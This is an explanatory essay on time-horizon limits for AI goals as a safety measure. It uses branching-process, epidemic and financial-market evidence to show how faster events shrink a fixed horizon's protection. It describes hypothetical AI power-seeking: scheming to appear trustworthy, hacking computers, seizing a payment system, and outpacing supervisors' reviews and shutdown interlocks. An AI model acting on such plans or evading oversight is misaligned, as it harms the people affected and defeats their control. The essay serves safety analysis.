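# Fixed time horizons for AI goals when events speed up

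## What is a horizon limit on an AI's goal, and what is it meant to confine?

An AI agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings and takes actions to achieve a goal. The goal ranks outcomes. A program that manages savings might rank them by the account balance, and one that writes software by whether the code passes its tests. Neither goal specifies how far into the future outcomes count. The balance could matter tonight, at the owner's retirement, or at every moment from now on. The goal's horizon is the point in time after which outcomes no longer count for the agent.

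Some AI safety researchers see a short horizon as a way to contain an agent whose goal is slightly wrong. They worry that such an agent would seek power. Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable agent with a long-term goal has a reason to gather them and to stop people from taking them back. If the goal expires in an hour or a day, most of that effort would bring results too late to be worthwhile. Researchers call an agent myopic when its goal, or the training behind the goal, rewards only near-term outcomes.

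In the mathematics of such agents the horizon is a single number. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a paper on safety mechanisms for hypothetical machines with human-level general intelligence, writes the quantity that an agent maximises as

U = E( Σ γᵗ Rₜ ), with t running from l to h.

Here Rₜ is the reward at time step t, E is the expected value, and h is the horizon, the last step whose reward counts in the sum. The factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead has about 35% of its full weight, and one fifty steps ahead has about 0.5%. Discounting gradually shrinks the weight of later rewards but never excludes them completely, as the horizon does. If h is infinite, γ generally has to be below 1 for the sum to have a definite value.

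A time step is one cycle in which the agent observes and acts, and it has no fixed length in seconds. A thousand steps take nearly seventeen hours if each lasts a minute, and one second if each lasts a millisecond. When people propose that an AI system should look no further ahead than "a day", they instead mean a wall-clock horizon, measured in seconds, hours or days.

### Three limits that people run together

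The terms "short-horizon AI" and "time-limited AI" can refer to a limit on which outcomes the goal counts, how far ahead the agent plans, or how long it runs. An AI can easily have one of these limits without the others.

An agent whose goal is the highest possible balance at midnight gains nothing from a profit that arrives a minute later, even if it can foresee that profit. This limit on the goal is separate from how far ahead the agent plans and how long it runs. A chess program that searches six moves ahead still has the goal of winning the game, which may last another fifty moves. An agent with a one-day goal can run for years, and an operator can switch an agent off every evening without changing the period its goal covers. If that period is the next ten years, the agent has a reason to spend its day on arrangements that keep working after it stops, such as standing orders or a second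 program on another machine.

A one-day horizon can also be either a fixed deadline or a moving window, and agents with these two kinds of horizon can behave quite differently. An agent whose goal ends at midnight has less and less time ahead of it as the evening goes on. An agent whose goal always covers the next twenty-four hours has a full day ahead at every moment, and its preferences shift as the window moves. At noon it is indifferent to the next day's afternoon, but by evening it cares what happens then.

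An action's effects can outlast any of these limits. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives examples in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training to gain power later. A company may train a chatbot on short exchanges with users, but it wants the chatbot to refuse help with a bomb even if nobody will set the bomb off for a decade. Carlsmith also points out that nobody would accept an AI system that completed a short task by a method that poisoned the drinking water a century from now. A goal with a short horizon gives the agent no reason to cause these harms or to avoid them.

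An agent's indifference to what happens after its horizon can itself cause damage. An agent that maximises tonight's bank balance may sell machinery that the business needs tomorrow. If an agent's goal matched human wishes perfectly, shortening its horizon would at first make matters worse, because the agent would use up things that would be valuable only later.

The horizon is supposed to limit the agent's footprint, meaning the people, systems and states of the world that its pursuit of the goal affects. It does so indirectly, by removing reasons to enlarge the footprint, in the hope that the footprint will then stay small.

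### One day to make money

Suppose an agent is instructed to maximise the money in a bank account for one day and then to make its own shutdown as likely as possible. This instruction combines a horizon on the goal with a limit on running time. The agent might still steal or defraud people during the day. The argument for this design is that the worst strategies look unattractive over so short a span. Making itself more capable takes time at the start and brings benefits later, as does a long deception in which the agent behaves well for months to win trust. Even if the agent hid copies of itself, those copies would have nothing to pursue after the deadline.

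The shutdown clause is weaker than it looks because it gives the agent a new objective at the end of the day. An agent trying to make sure it shuts down might act against anyone who could interfere. The risk is smaller if the goal rewards only the act of shutting down and doesn't require the agent to stay off, since a working switch would then satisfy it. But safety would then depend on the exact wording of the second objective, which the horizon was supposed to make less important.

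Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that a long horizon gives an agent more time to gain and use power, and makes it easier to justify moves that set it back temporarily, such as appearing trustworthy in order to be deployed. Myopic agents have less time, and are more likely to give up a form of power once they have finished using it. Carlsmith's 2023 report gives the example of a world where no AI system could seize control in less than six months. An agent that seeks only reward within a shorter period would then have no incentive to support an attempt. It might even gain by reporting other systems that were planning one, if doing so earned it reward in time.

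A small calculation shows how the protection works and what it depends on. Suppose an agent earns one unit an hour by honest trading. It could instead spend s hours breaking into other people's computers, earning nothing meanwhile, and then earn m units an hour for the rest of its horizon of H hours. Leaving aside the chance of getting caught, the break-in pays if

m × (H − s) > H.

Let m be 10 and s be 22 hours. Over a one-day horizon, the break-in yields 20 units and honest trading yields 24, so the agent has no reason to attempt the break-in. A more capable agent that could do the same break-in in 2 hours would earn 220 units from it over the same day. Honest trading now yields more only for horizons shorter than about 2 hours and 13 minutes, down from a little over 24 hours, even though the agent's goal hasn't changed.

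No horizon length is safe for every agent. As a designer shortens the horizon of an agent with a flawed goal, the agent should eventually become too short-sighted to be very destructive, and fairly easy to control. How short the horizon must be depends on what the agent can do. A very capable system might do enormous damage within hours, and giving it a horizon of even a few seconds would be risky. This is one reason some researchers have turned to a more extreme form of myopia, in which the system considers only its current task and gives no weight to later consequences.

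### Getting the limit into the agent

Everything so far assumes that the designer can decide what the goal counts. With present methods, that control is indirect. Developers train a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system towards higher scores. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the training process scores the system. The horizon of the resulting goal may differ from the length of the episode, though the two are easy to confuse.

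Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of the 2023 report, explains why that is a mistake. He separates the unit that a developer happens to call an episode, such as one game of chess, from the period whose consequences actually feed back into training. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, that period cannot exceed six months, because no later consequence could have influenced any adjustment. It may be much shorter. But the system can still learn a goal that reaches further. Train an agent to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes, and it may learn to want gold coins for all time, since both goals can score equally well within the ten minutes. (For a similar reason, training a language model to predict the next word does not guarantee that it plans only one word ahead.)

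A goal can also be unlimited even when its wording looks limited. Carlsmith describes a system that seeks the reward for one bounded piece of work, where the reward is a number in a database. If the system's goal is that nobody ever edits the number, it has a reason to guard the database indefinitely, long after the work is finished.

People and institutions also want AI to run factories and manage scientific experiments over years, and Carlsmith expects competition to push developers towards automating long-term aims more fully. He sees this as one of two problems with relying on myopia; the other is that myopia is difficult to ensure through training. His later report offers a partial answer. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally by the end of next year and asks an AI for a plan. The AI's only aim is approval for each immediate suggestion. Carlsmith argues that if the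 person can recognise good steps without being able to think of them, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the billion dollars, even though its goal never extends past the next approval. I find no reason to think this fails in principle, but it depends heavily on the person's ability to judge the steps, and its consequences are meant to last for years.

Holtman avoids the uncertainty of training by writing the limit into the planner. At every time step, his agent uses a model of the world to project the future and picks the action with the best projected result. In the short-time-horizon agent, he cuts that projection off after N time steps. After each action, the agent observes what happened and projects N steps again from the new position. Because this planning window moves forward with each step, the agent can keep acting indefinitely while never planning more than N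 steps ahead.

Holtman claims three benefits for the horizon limit. The agent never invests in new capabilities that would pay off only after more than N steps, so overseers can more easily interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes. The reward function is also easier to design, because a mistake about events in the far future has no immediate consequences for safety. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short sight.

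The important claim is the one about investments, and it covers only those that take more than N steps to pay off. Investments that pay off sooner remain attractive, and a long run of them could leave the agent with abilities it never planned to have. How much the agent can accomplish in N steps depends on its surroundings and its skill, which the designer doesn't fix by choosing N.

The same paper deals with running time separately. Holtman gives another agent three safety interlocks, which are devices that stop a machine under set conditions. The first is a stop button that people can press. The second halts the agent after T_max time steps, in case its human overseers can no longer act. The third halts it if its measured ability to achieve its goal rises above a ceiling, because an agent whose power grew suddenly might innovate too fast for anyone to reach the button. The agent's projections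 leave out the interlocks, which removes its direct incentive to disable them, but Holtman accepts that indirect incentives remain and recommends several redundant layers of protection. N and T_max both count time steps, so neither can be converted into hours until someone decides how long a step takes. Halting the agent also does not undo what it has already set in motion.

### When the contents of a day change

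Carlsmith's 2021 discussion of myopia contains a qualification that bears on all these designs. A very capable system could do a lot of harm even in a short time, Carlsmith notes, and which horizons count as "short enough to be safe" depends on how much an agent can get done within them, so a horizon that was safe once may not stay safe. (He adds in a footnote that an agent might also tamper with its own clock.)

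Carlsmith returned to this idea in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), where an adequate time horizon is one of the conditions for an AI system to seek power in dangerous ways. The horizon must be long enough for the system to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, might not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. Carlsmith writes that the required horizon depends on how fast the system can get and use the power, though he expects the most problematic forms of power-seeking to need a decent amount of patience.

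Both works make the point in a sentence or two, and elsewhere it seems to have been made mostly in passing. Neither discusses how quickly a safe span might shrink, or distinguishes the two ways it could. An agent may become more skilful while the world around it runs at the same pace, as in the break-in that went from taking 22 hours to taking 2. Or the world itself may speed up, because other AI systems answer messages, trade, run experiments and make decisions faster than people did. A designer who tested one agent thoroughly and then froze its abilities would have dealt with the first change but could still be caught out by the second. Carlsmith's remark leaves open whether a wall-clock horizon can hold under that second change, and whether a horizon set in events would hold better.

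## Why would the same duration reach further when events come faster?

When news crossed the Atlantic by ship, nothing a merchant did in London could affect New York for weeks, however skilful he was. A merchant who cared only about the next day therefore had no reason to think about New York.

Optical fibre has removed most of that protection. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, according to O'Reilly's *Primer on Latency and Bandwidth*, a chapter of a textbook on computer networks, so a signal could cross half the globe in about 0.1 seconds. Real signals take longer, partly because undersea cables detour around fishing grounds, anchorages and earthquake zones, as Brodsky (2025) explains in *It's Time To Learn About Latency*. O'Reilly puts the round trip between New York and Sydney at 200 to 300 milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds, a signal could make that round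 trip 12,000 times in an hour.

Distance on Earth therefore rules out very little for any horizon longer than about a second. Most of the remaining delay is the time people and machines take to respond. A message may arrive in a tenth of a second, but the recipient might not answer until the next morning.

### How many links fit into a day

The reaction time, τ, is the delay between an event and the next event it causes. If an email arrives at noon and leads a manager to order spare parts at one o'clock, the reaction time is one hour. The order may lead to a delivery, which leads to a payment, and so on. The causal depth of an action is the number of links in the longest chain of events that follows from it.

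If every reaction takes the same time τ, a chain can have at most T/τ links within a horizon of length T. A 24-hour horizon allows 24 links when each reaction takes an hour, 144 when each takes ten minutes, and 86,400 when each takes a second. A designer would have to cut the horizon from 24 hours to 4 to keep the limit at 24 links after reactions speed up from an hour to ten minutes.

A deep chain can still be a small effect. If each event causes exactly one more, 144 links amount to only 145 events, counting the one that started the chain. The size of the effect also depends on the follow-on number, R, which is the average number of further events that one event directly causes. (Researchers who study financial markets call it the branching ratio, and have estimated it from trading records.) One event causes R others on average, those cause R² between them, and the average total within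 the horizon is

N = 1 + R + R² + … + R^(T/τ).

The table gives this total for a horizon of 24 hours.

| Follow-on number R | Hourly reactions (24 links) | Ten-minute reactions (144 links) | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.98 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 77 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 145 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 472 | 1.5 trillion | no limit |

With R at 1.2, hourly reactions produce about 470 events in a day. Ten-minute reactions would produce 1.5 trillion, which exceeds any real population. If each event involved a different person, the ten-minute chain would run out of people after a little over 19 hours. Growth would slow well before then, because more and more messages would go to people who had already received them, which would lower R. The formula still shows how sensitive the total is to speed. Halving the reaction time squares the number of events in the last round, so going from hourly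 to half-hourly reactions raises it from about 80 to about 6,300.

With R at 0.8, speeding up hourly reactions makes almost no difference to what happens in a day. Each round is a fifth smaller than the one before, so the chain has nearly died out after 24 links and another 120 add almost nothing. But if each reaction took twelve hours, a day would fit only two links, and on average only 2.4 of the eventual 5 events would happen in time. With R at 0.99, the chain fades so slowly that even with hourly reactions, the day ends long before the chain does. Speed therefore matters greatly when R is above 1 or when the deadline was cutting off a chain that had further to run.

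These totals are averages, and single chains vary widely around them. Suppose the number of events each event causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. About 69% of chains with R at 1.2 would then die out on their own, and the very large average would come entirely from the other 31%. Shortening the reaction time doesn't change those odds.

### Do real chains behave this way?

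Mathematicians call this kind of model a branching process, and have used it to study how surnames survive and how neutrons multiply in nuclear reactors. Iribarren and Moro (2007), in *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks*, tested a version of it on email. Subscribers to an online newsletter in eleven European countries received incentives to recommend it to friends and colleagues, who could recommend it in turn. The campaigns reached 31,183 people. The researchers could follow the messages at every step.

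Only about 9% of the people who received a recommendation passed it on, to an average of about three others, which gives a follow-on number of roughly 0.26. The model used these figures to predict an average chain of 4.39 people, and the real average was 4.34. Some chains were far larger, including one in Spain that reached 122 people, because a few participants sent many more recommendations than the rest. A follow-on number below 1 limits the average size of a chain but doesn't cap any particular one. No campaign had a follow-on number above 1, so the match supports the model for chains that die out, while Iribarren and Moro relied on calculation for chains that grow.

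The comparison of hourly and ten-minute reactions also assumes that τ can change while R stays the same. The email data offer some support for this. People who forwarded the message took 1.5 days on average. *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011), a later analysis of the campaigns, reports practically no correlation (−0.05) between their delay and the number of messages they sent. But this compares quick people with slow people, so it can't show what would happen if everyone became quicker. A person who has to deal with new messages every ten minutes might well forward fewer of them.

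Using a single reaction time is a more serious simplification. Some recipients in the campaigns waited as long as 69 days, and Iribarren and Moro found that such uneven delays speed up growth when R is above 1 and slow the decline when R is below 1. If R had been 2, the time scale of growth would have been 1.5 days in a conventional model using the average delay, but about 7 hours with the real spread of delays, because the fastest responders account for most of the early growth. Below 1, the slowest responders prolong the activity. With 10,000 starting participants, it ended after 17 days in the conventional model and after about a year in the realistic one.

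The average reaction time can therefore be long even when some chains of events move very fast. If each event causes 2.4 further events, half of them after a minute and half after a day, the average delay is about twelve hours. But the one-minute reactions alone form chains with an R of 1.2, and a day is long enough for 1,440 links. If AI systems take over only part of the correspondence in some trade, people may go on replying as slowly as before while the chains that matter run at machine speed.

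### Three different claims about speed

The claim that a one-day horizon "reaches further" in a faster world could mean that more of an unchanged effect falls within the day, that the eventual effect becomes larger, or that plans that used to take too long now produce results within the day. These interpretations require different assumptions and have different implications for safety.

A shorter reaction time is enough to bring an effect within the day, even if the effect itself is unchanged. For epidemics, *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* (Dushoff and Park, 2021) calls the average number of new infections per case the epidemic's strength, and its rate of growth its speed. The generation interval connects the two. It is the time between one person's infection and that person infecting someone else, so it corresponds to the reaction time. *The importance of the generation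 interval in investigating dynamics and control* explains that strength has no unit of time. In a simple model where everyone mixes evenly, strength determines the final size of the epidemic, so shortening only the interval makes the same epidemic happen sooner.

If all generation intervals equal τ, then R = e^(rτ), where r is the growth rate. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a paper on the two viruses in the Netherlands, uses this relation and the doubling time formula, ln 2 / r. With R at 1.2, the number of new events doubles every 3.8 hours if reactions take an hour, and every 38 minutes if they take ten minutes.

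When effects arrive sooner, an agent with a one-day goal has a new reason to exploit knock-on effects that used to arrive too late to count, but it may also have a new reason for caution. If the agent defrauds a customer on Monday and the customer complains on Thursday, the complaint comes too late to matter to the agent's goal. But if events speed up so that the complaint and the refund both arrive on Monday evening, the agent has to weigh that loss when deciding whether to commit the fraud.

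### When the eventual effect grows

A shorter reaction time can also make the total effect larger if an opposing process doesn't speed up. For example, people may still take a few hours to forget a rumour, or an operator may still need an hour to notice a fault.

Badie-Modiri, Rizi and colleagues studied this kind of race in *Directed Percolation in Temporal Networks* (2021), using records of about 325 million mobile phone calls and 266 million mentions between Twitter users, as well as flights and public transport. They asked how far an effect could travel from a random contact if each later contact had to follow the previous one within a set waiting time. When that time was short, the effect could reach only a tiny part of the network. Around a threshold, its possible reach rose steeply to a size comparable to the whole network. The threshold was about 7.5 hours for the phone calls and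 25 minutes for the Twitter mentions. *Directed Percolation in Random Temporal Network Models with Heterogeneities* (2021), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes such spreading as a competition between reproduction and recovery.

If everyone's calls came twice as fast, in the same pattern, the threshold for the phone network would fall from 7.5 hours to 3.75. A rumour that each person forgets after five hours would die out quickly at the original rate but could reach much of the network at the faster one. The real threshold for a rumour would be higher, because the study counts every path along which something could spread, and most callers would not repeat the rumour in every call. Average activity is again a poor guide to the threshold, as a simple model with randomly timed contacts put the Twitter threshold at 119 hours.

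Whether people can stop a growing chain also depends on how fast they act relative to its growth. Dushoff and Park show that if a control measure finds and isolates cases at a steady rate, the spread ends only when that rate at least matches the epidemic's growth rate. For the chain with R at 1.2, operators who track down active events must therefore stop them within about 5.5 hours on average when reactions take an hour, and within about 55 minutes when reactions take ten minutes.

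A team that takes four hours on average to respond would reduce the slower chain's R from 1.2 to 0.93, so the chain would die out after about 15 events. If reactions took ten minutes, the same team working just as hard would reduce R only to 1.15, and the chain would keep growing until it ran out of people or systems to affect. These results don't depend on what the agent wants, and a short horizon gives it no reason to help the team.

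Observers who see only the growth may not know whether R or the reaction time has changed. An R of 1.2 with hourly reactions produces the same growth per hour as an R of about 1.03 with ten-minute reactions. Dushoff and Park describe a similar problem with HIV. Researchers know how fast the epidemic grew but are less sure how much transmission happens soon after infection, and their estimate of R is lower if more of it happens early. An operator would likewise need to measure the reaction time as well as the growth to predict what a further speed-up would do.

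### When slow plans become worthwhile

A horizon limit protects people only while dangerous plans take too long to succeed within the horizon, as Carlsmith also notes in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*. The claim about plans is therefore the most damaging to such a limit.

Many plans are slow because they involve other parties. For example, an agent might need 40 rounds of exchange with suppliers, bank staff and other software to gain control of a company's payment system, and have to wait for each reply before writing the next message. The plan would take 40 hours if each round took an hour, but 3 hours and 20 minutes if each round took five minutes, provided that no step had to wait for something slower.

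In the earlier break-in calculation, the agent can earn one unit an hour honestly, or earn nothing during the plan's 40 rounds and ten units an hour afterwards. If the people and programs it deals with take an hour to reply, a one-day horizon ends before the plan has earned anything. If they reply in five minutes, the plan earns about 207 units by the end of the day, compared with 24 from honest work. The horizon below which the plan is unattractive falls from about 44 hours to 3 hours and 42 minutes, even though the agent's skill and goal have not changed.

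If all activity ran twelve times as fast, income from the plan and from honest work would both rise twelvefold, and the comparison between them would stay the same. A one-day horizon would then affect the agent's choices as a twelve-day horizon does in the slower world. Uneven changes are harder to predict. For example, if fraud investigators speed up more than the agent's other contacts, the plan could become less attractive despite the faster replies.

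### Spreading and steering

An agent steers an effect by observing what its last action did and choosing the next one accordingly, so each extra cycle is another chance to correct a mistake. A rumour, by contrast, spreads without anyone directing it. The person who started it may not know where it has gone and can't make it reach a particular listener.

These corrections can make an unreliable plan dependable. Suppose that each attempt at one of the payment plan's 40 rounds fails four times out of five. An agent that wrote all its messages in advance and ignored the replies would practically never succeed, but one that notices each failure and tries again needs 200 attempts on average. That takes more than eight days at an hour per attempt, and 16 hours and 40 minutes at five minutes per attempt. One day allows 288 five-minute attempts, so the agent would finish within the day in more than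 99 cases out of 100. This works only if the agent can recover from its failures. If a bank catches an attempted theft, it may close the account, and the agent then can't try again however fast the replies are.

Steering also weakens the reassuring result for chains with R below 1. When R is 0.8, such a chain produces about 5 events, however fast the reactions are, but an agent can keep starting new chains. If it starts one every hour and reactions take an hour, about 100 events will happen by the end of the day. If both intervals shrink to ten minutes, about 700 will. The agent can also watch which chains do best and start more of those, which doesn't happen when events spread without steering.

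People who supervise an agent also steer, and they need information and time to do it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control in machines and living things, described human action as "a feedback action" in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that the power to change a machine's course is not enough if the operator doesn't know that a change is necessary. When a machine handles its data faster than people can, he warned, they may not know until too late when to turn it off. His example was a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

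A supervisor who reviews an agent's work every hour has 24 opportunities a day to correct it, however fast the agent works. If the agent's cycle shortens from an hour to five minutes, it takes twelve actions between reviews instead of one, and it can base each action on the result of the one before.

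## Did a fixed interval carry more influence once trading was automated?

Financial markets are probably the best-measured human activity that machines have sped up. Exchanges record the time and price of every trade, so researchers can compare the same shares or contracts before and after computers took over much of the trading. If a faster world fits more consequences into the same period, the later records should show it.

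Researchers have looked for this by measuring how long the share prices of related companies take to move together, and by estimating the follow-on number R, the average number of further price changes that each price change directly causes. Both methods have led to disagreements, largely because the answer depends on the length of the interval studied.

### How long related prices take to move together

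If a new tax makes soft drinks less profitable, the shares of both Coca-Cola and Pepsi should fall. To check how closely two shares move together, a researcher can divide the trading day into equal windows, measure how much each share rose or fell in each window, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of changes. The correlation is 1 if one share's change is always the same positive multiple of the other's, and 0 if the changes have no linear relation.

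In 1979, T. W. Epps reported that this correlation shrinks as the windows get shorter, a pattern researchers now call the Epps effect. Two shares that move together over several hours can look almost unrelated over ten seconds. The window length at which the correlation approaches its full value indicates how long news takes to affect both prices.

Two kinds of delay could cause the effect. A recorded price stays the same until the next trade, so if Pepsi's shares trade a minute after Coca-Cola's, the same news appears in Pepsi's price a minute later. More frequent trading would shorten this delay. But traders also need time to hear the news, judge it and act, which may take just as long however often the shares trade.

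Tóth and Kertész (2008), in *The Epps effect revisited*, tried to tell these explanations apart using New York Stock Exchange records. Between 1993 and 2003, trading became roughly five to ten times more frequent. For each pair of shares, they treated the average correlation over windows of 100 to 150 minutes as the full correlation. They found the window length at which the correlation reached 63% of that value (1 − 1/e, a common convention for processes that level off gradually). The table gives this length in seconds for three pairs.

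| Year | Caterpillar and Deere | Coca-Cola and Pepsi | Merck and Johnson & Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 940 | 920 | 800 |
| 1997 | 620 | 760 | 420 |
| 2000 | 1,320 | 1,040 | 880 |
| 2003 | 700 | 800 | 1,060 |

If waiting for the next trade had been the only delay, the 1993 times of 13 to 16 minutes should have fallen to between one and three minutes by 2003, but they were still 12 to 18 minutes. The figures vary too much from year to year to rule out a modest decline, but a fivefold decline would be obvious.

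Tóth and Kertész concluded that the delay reflects human reaction time. In every pair of shares they studied, a movement in one was related to later movements in the other for 5 to 15 minutes. Earlier studies had found that prices take about as long to adjust to a news announcement. A companion paper, *Modeling the Epps effect of cross correlations in asset prices* (Tóth, Tóth and Kertész, 2007), gives the same explanation. The evidence is indirect, because trading records don't show who made each trade or why. It consists of the similar durations and the finding that trading frequency doesn't explain the result.

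### Delays that did shrink

In an earlier paper, *Increasing market efficiency*, the same two researchers, Tóth and Kertész, reported a result that seems to conflict with this. They examined 190 frequently traded shares on the same exchange over the same years and found that correlations over 100-second windows had risen strongly, which they described as a weakening of the Epps effect.

Part of the difference comes from the method. Correlations over long windows also change from year to year as the economy changes. If a pair's long-window correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the delay stays the same, its correlation over 100 seconds doubles too. The later paper removes this effect by dividing each curve by its long-window value.

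The earlier paper also measured the lag between pairs of shares in which one regularly moves first and the other follows. These lags became shorter between 1993 and 2003. In the early 1980s, the movements of large companies' shares helped to predict how smaller companies' shares would move the next day, with a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.20. By the end of the 1990s, that correlation could no longer be distinguished from noise. The later paper left out pairs with a noticeable lag, so its finding of no change applies only to shares that already moved at about the same time.

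In *Time scales involved in market emergence*, Kwapień, Drożdż and Speth compared Epps's 1971 figures for Ford and General Motors with data from 1998 and 1999. The correlation over a whole day was similar in both periods, but in the later data it reached comparable levels in much shorter windows. They also found traces of shared movement among large American companies within a minute or less.

Kwapień and colleagues also tested how much the waiting time between trades matters. For Citigroup and General Electric, they kept only trades that occurred in the same second as a trade in the other share. This removed about nine-tenths of General Electric's trades, yet the correlation over one minute almost doubled. They called trading frequency one of the most important influences on how quickly shares begin to move together, but acknowledged that it could not explain the whole effect.

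These results may fit together if the main delay was at first the wait for a trade and later the time people took to absorb news. Suppose people take 10 minutes to absorb a piece of news, and the next trade comes 30 minutes after that. Cutting the wait for a trade to one minute reduces the total from 40 minutes to 11. Cutting it further to six seconds reduces the total only to 10 minutes and 6 seconds. If so, more frequent trading would have helped a great deal after 1971 and very little after 1993. This is only a conjecture, since the comparison with 1971 depends mainly on one pair of car makers.

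### Counting trades or shares instead of seconds

A market's pace can be measured in trade time or volume time as well as clock time. Trade time advances by one unit with each trade, and volume time advances by one unit with each share traded. A sale of five shares therefore counts as one unit of trade time and five units of volume time. On both measures, a busy minute lasts longer than a quiet one.

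In *The Epps effect under alternative sampling schemes*, Chang, Pienaar and Gebbie (2020) compared the three clocks using four bank shares on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange over five days in June 2019. For trade time, they gave each pair of shares a common clock that advanced whenever either share traded. For volume time, they divided each share's daily volume into an equal number of blocks and averaged the price within each block.

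The Epps effect appeared on all three clocks. In trade time, correlations levelled off after about 100 units, while in ordinary time they were still rising after 300 seconds. In volume time they rose in a straight line and stayed lower at the longer intervals. Simulated prices behaved similarly, but Chang and colleagues could not explain the straight line, and their results hold only for shares that are already clearly correlated. The faster rise in trade time is also hard to interpret, because 100 trades take more than eight minutes if a pair trades every five seconds on average.

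A few days of trading can't show whether seconds or trade counts are more reliable as a market speeds up, but the New York data offer a hint. Suppose a pair of shares traded every ten seconds in 1993 and five to ten times as often in 2003. A 15-minute adjustment would have spanned 90 trades in 1993 and 450 to 900 in 2003, so a limit of 90 trades would have covered all of it in 1993 but at most the first three minutes in 2003. Seconds were the steadier unit for this delay because human reactions did not speed up along with the trading.

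### When machines do the reacting

Some price adjustments do not require anyone to interpret news. A futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so their prices should move almost identically. If the Chicago price rises first, a trader can briefly make a nearly certain profit by buying in New York and selling in Chicago. This is called arbitrage. A computer only has to detect the gap and send the orders before competing traders do.

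Budish, Cramton and Shim measured these gaps in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit available from a typical gap stayed about the same. They concluded that competition had raised the speed firms needed to profit from the gaps without making the gaps smaller or less common.

This is a clear case of the same effect arriving sooner. In 2005, a program with a 50-millisecond horizon would have reached its limit before a typical gap closed, but by 2011 the gap would have closed with more than 40 milliseconds left. A typical gap fit within a one-day horizon in both years.

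The steady profit also shows how competition can cancel out the gains from greater speed. A firm that could react in 20 milliseconds would have been quick enough for most gaps in 2005 but too slow for most in 2011. With the same abilities, it could have earned less within the same horizon because its rivals had become faster.

### How many price changes does one price change cause?

Counting the effects of a price change is harder than timing them, because the records do not say what caused what. Researchers usually rely on a Hawkes process, a statistical model that seismologists have also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. It gives the expected number of price changes per second at time t as

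λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

The background rate μ is the rate of price changes that come from outside the market, such as those that follow news. The sum runs over all earlier price changes, at times tᵢ. Each one temporarily makes further changes more likely, and the curve φ describes how this influence fades. The area under φ is the follow-on number R.

In this model, R is also the share of price changes caused by earlier ones. When R is 0.75, each change from outside the market leads to three more on average, so three out of every four changes come from within the market.

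Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to 24 million price changes in a Chicago futures contract on the S&P 500 between 1998 and 2010. They used the mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. This avoids counting the small jumps that occur when a buyer's order follows a seller's without any change in the balance of supply and demand.

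They fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Within each window, they assumed that the background rate was constant and that the influence of a price change faded exponentially at a single rate. They kept the windows short because markets are busier at some times of day than at others. Statistical tests rejected the fit in only 0.12% of the 10-minute windows, but in more than half of the hour-long windows.

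The estimated R, the share of price changes accounted for by the market's own earlier movements, was about 0.3 until the middle of 2000, rose to 0.6 by late 2002, and settled between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. Filimonov and Sornette noted that this growth coincided with the spread of automated trading.

Trading in the contract had also grown, from about 7,000 transactions a day in 1998 to 148,000 in 2009. To check whether this growth alone could explain the rise in R, the researchers kept the number of price changes on each day but scattered them randomly over that day. The high values of R disappeared, so a larger number of price changes does not produce a high estimate unless the changes also cluster in time. But the test cannot show whether each change had come to cause more changes than before, or the same number in quicker succession.

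### The same rise without a change in R

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud challenged the result in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), using data from the same futures contract. They argued that price changes influence the market over many time scales, from milliseconds to weeks, and that an exponential curve with a single rate of decay cannot describe this. They replaced it with a power law, in which the influence falls steeply at first and then fades very slowly. They also fitted the model to two months of trading at a time instead of half an hour or less.

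With these changes, R stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. But the shortest delay between a price change and its effects fell exponentially, at nearly the pace at which computer speed grew, doubling every 18 months. The number of mid-price changes did not rise much over the period, despite the growth in trading. According to Hardiman and colleagues, bursts of activity were as inevitable in 1998 as in 2011, but by 2011 they could unfold much faster.

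They then tested whether this speed-up could have distorted the earlier study's results. They generated artificial price changes with R fixed at 1 and shortened only the minimum delay, following the trend in the real data. When they analysed these records with the exponential curve and 30-minute windows, the estimate of R was below 1 and rose steadily over the years, much as in the earlier study, even though only the speed had changed. Filimonov and Sornette had themselves warned that short windows leave out slow influences and so underestimate R.

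The following year, Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, found a simpler way to make the same comparison, which does not require anyone to choose the shape of φ. Count the price changes in many windows of equal length, and let m be the average count and v its variance, a measure of how widely the counts are spread. Then

R ≈ 1 − √(m/v).

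If price changes are independent and come at a constant average rate, the variance equals the mean and the formula gives 0. If each change tends to set off others, some windows contain large clusters and others contain few changes, so the variance exceeds the mean. With an average of 20 changes per window and a variance of 80, the estimate is 0.5. With the same average and a variance of 500, it is 0.8.

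The formula underestimates R if the windows are too short to contain whole clusters, as when ten-second windows divide a cluster that lasts a minute. Hardiman and Bouchaud first kept the window at 30 seconds throughout, and the estimate rose over the years, as Filimonov and Sornette had reported. The rise disappeared when they halved the window every 18 months to match the market's increasing speed. Eight halvings over twelve years reduced the window to 1/256 of its original length.

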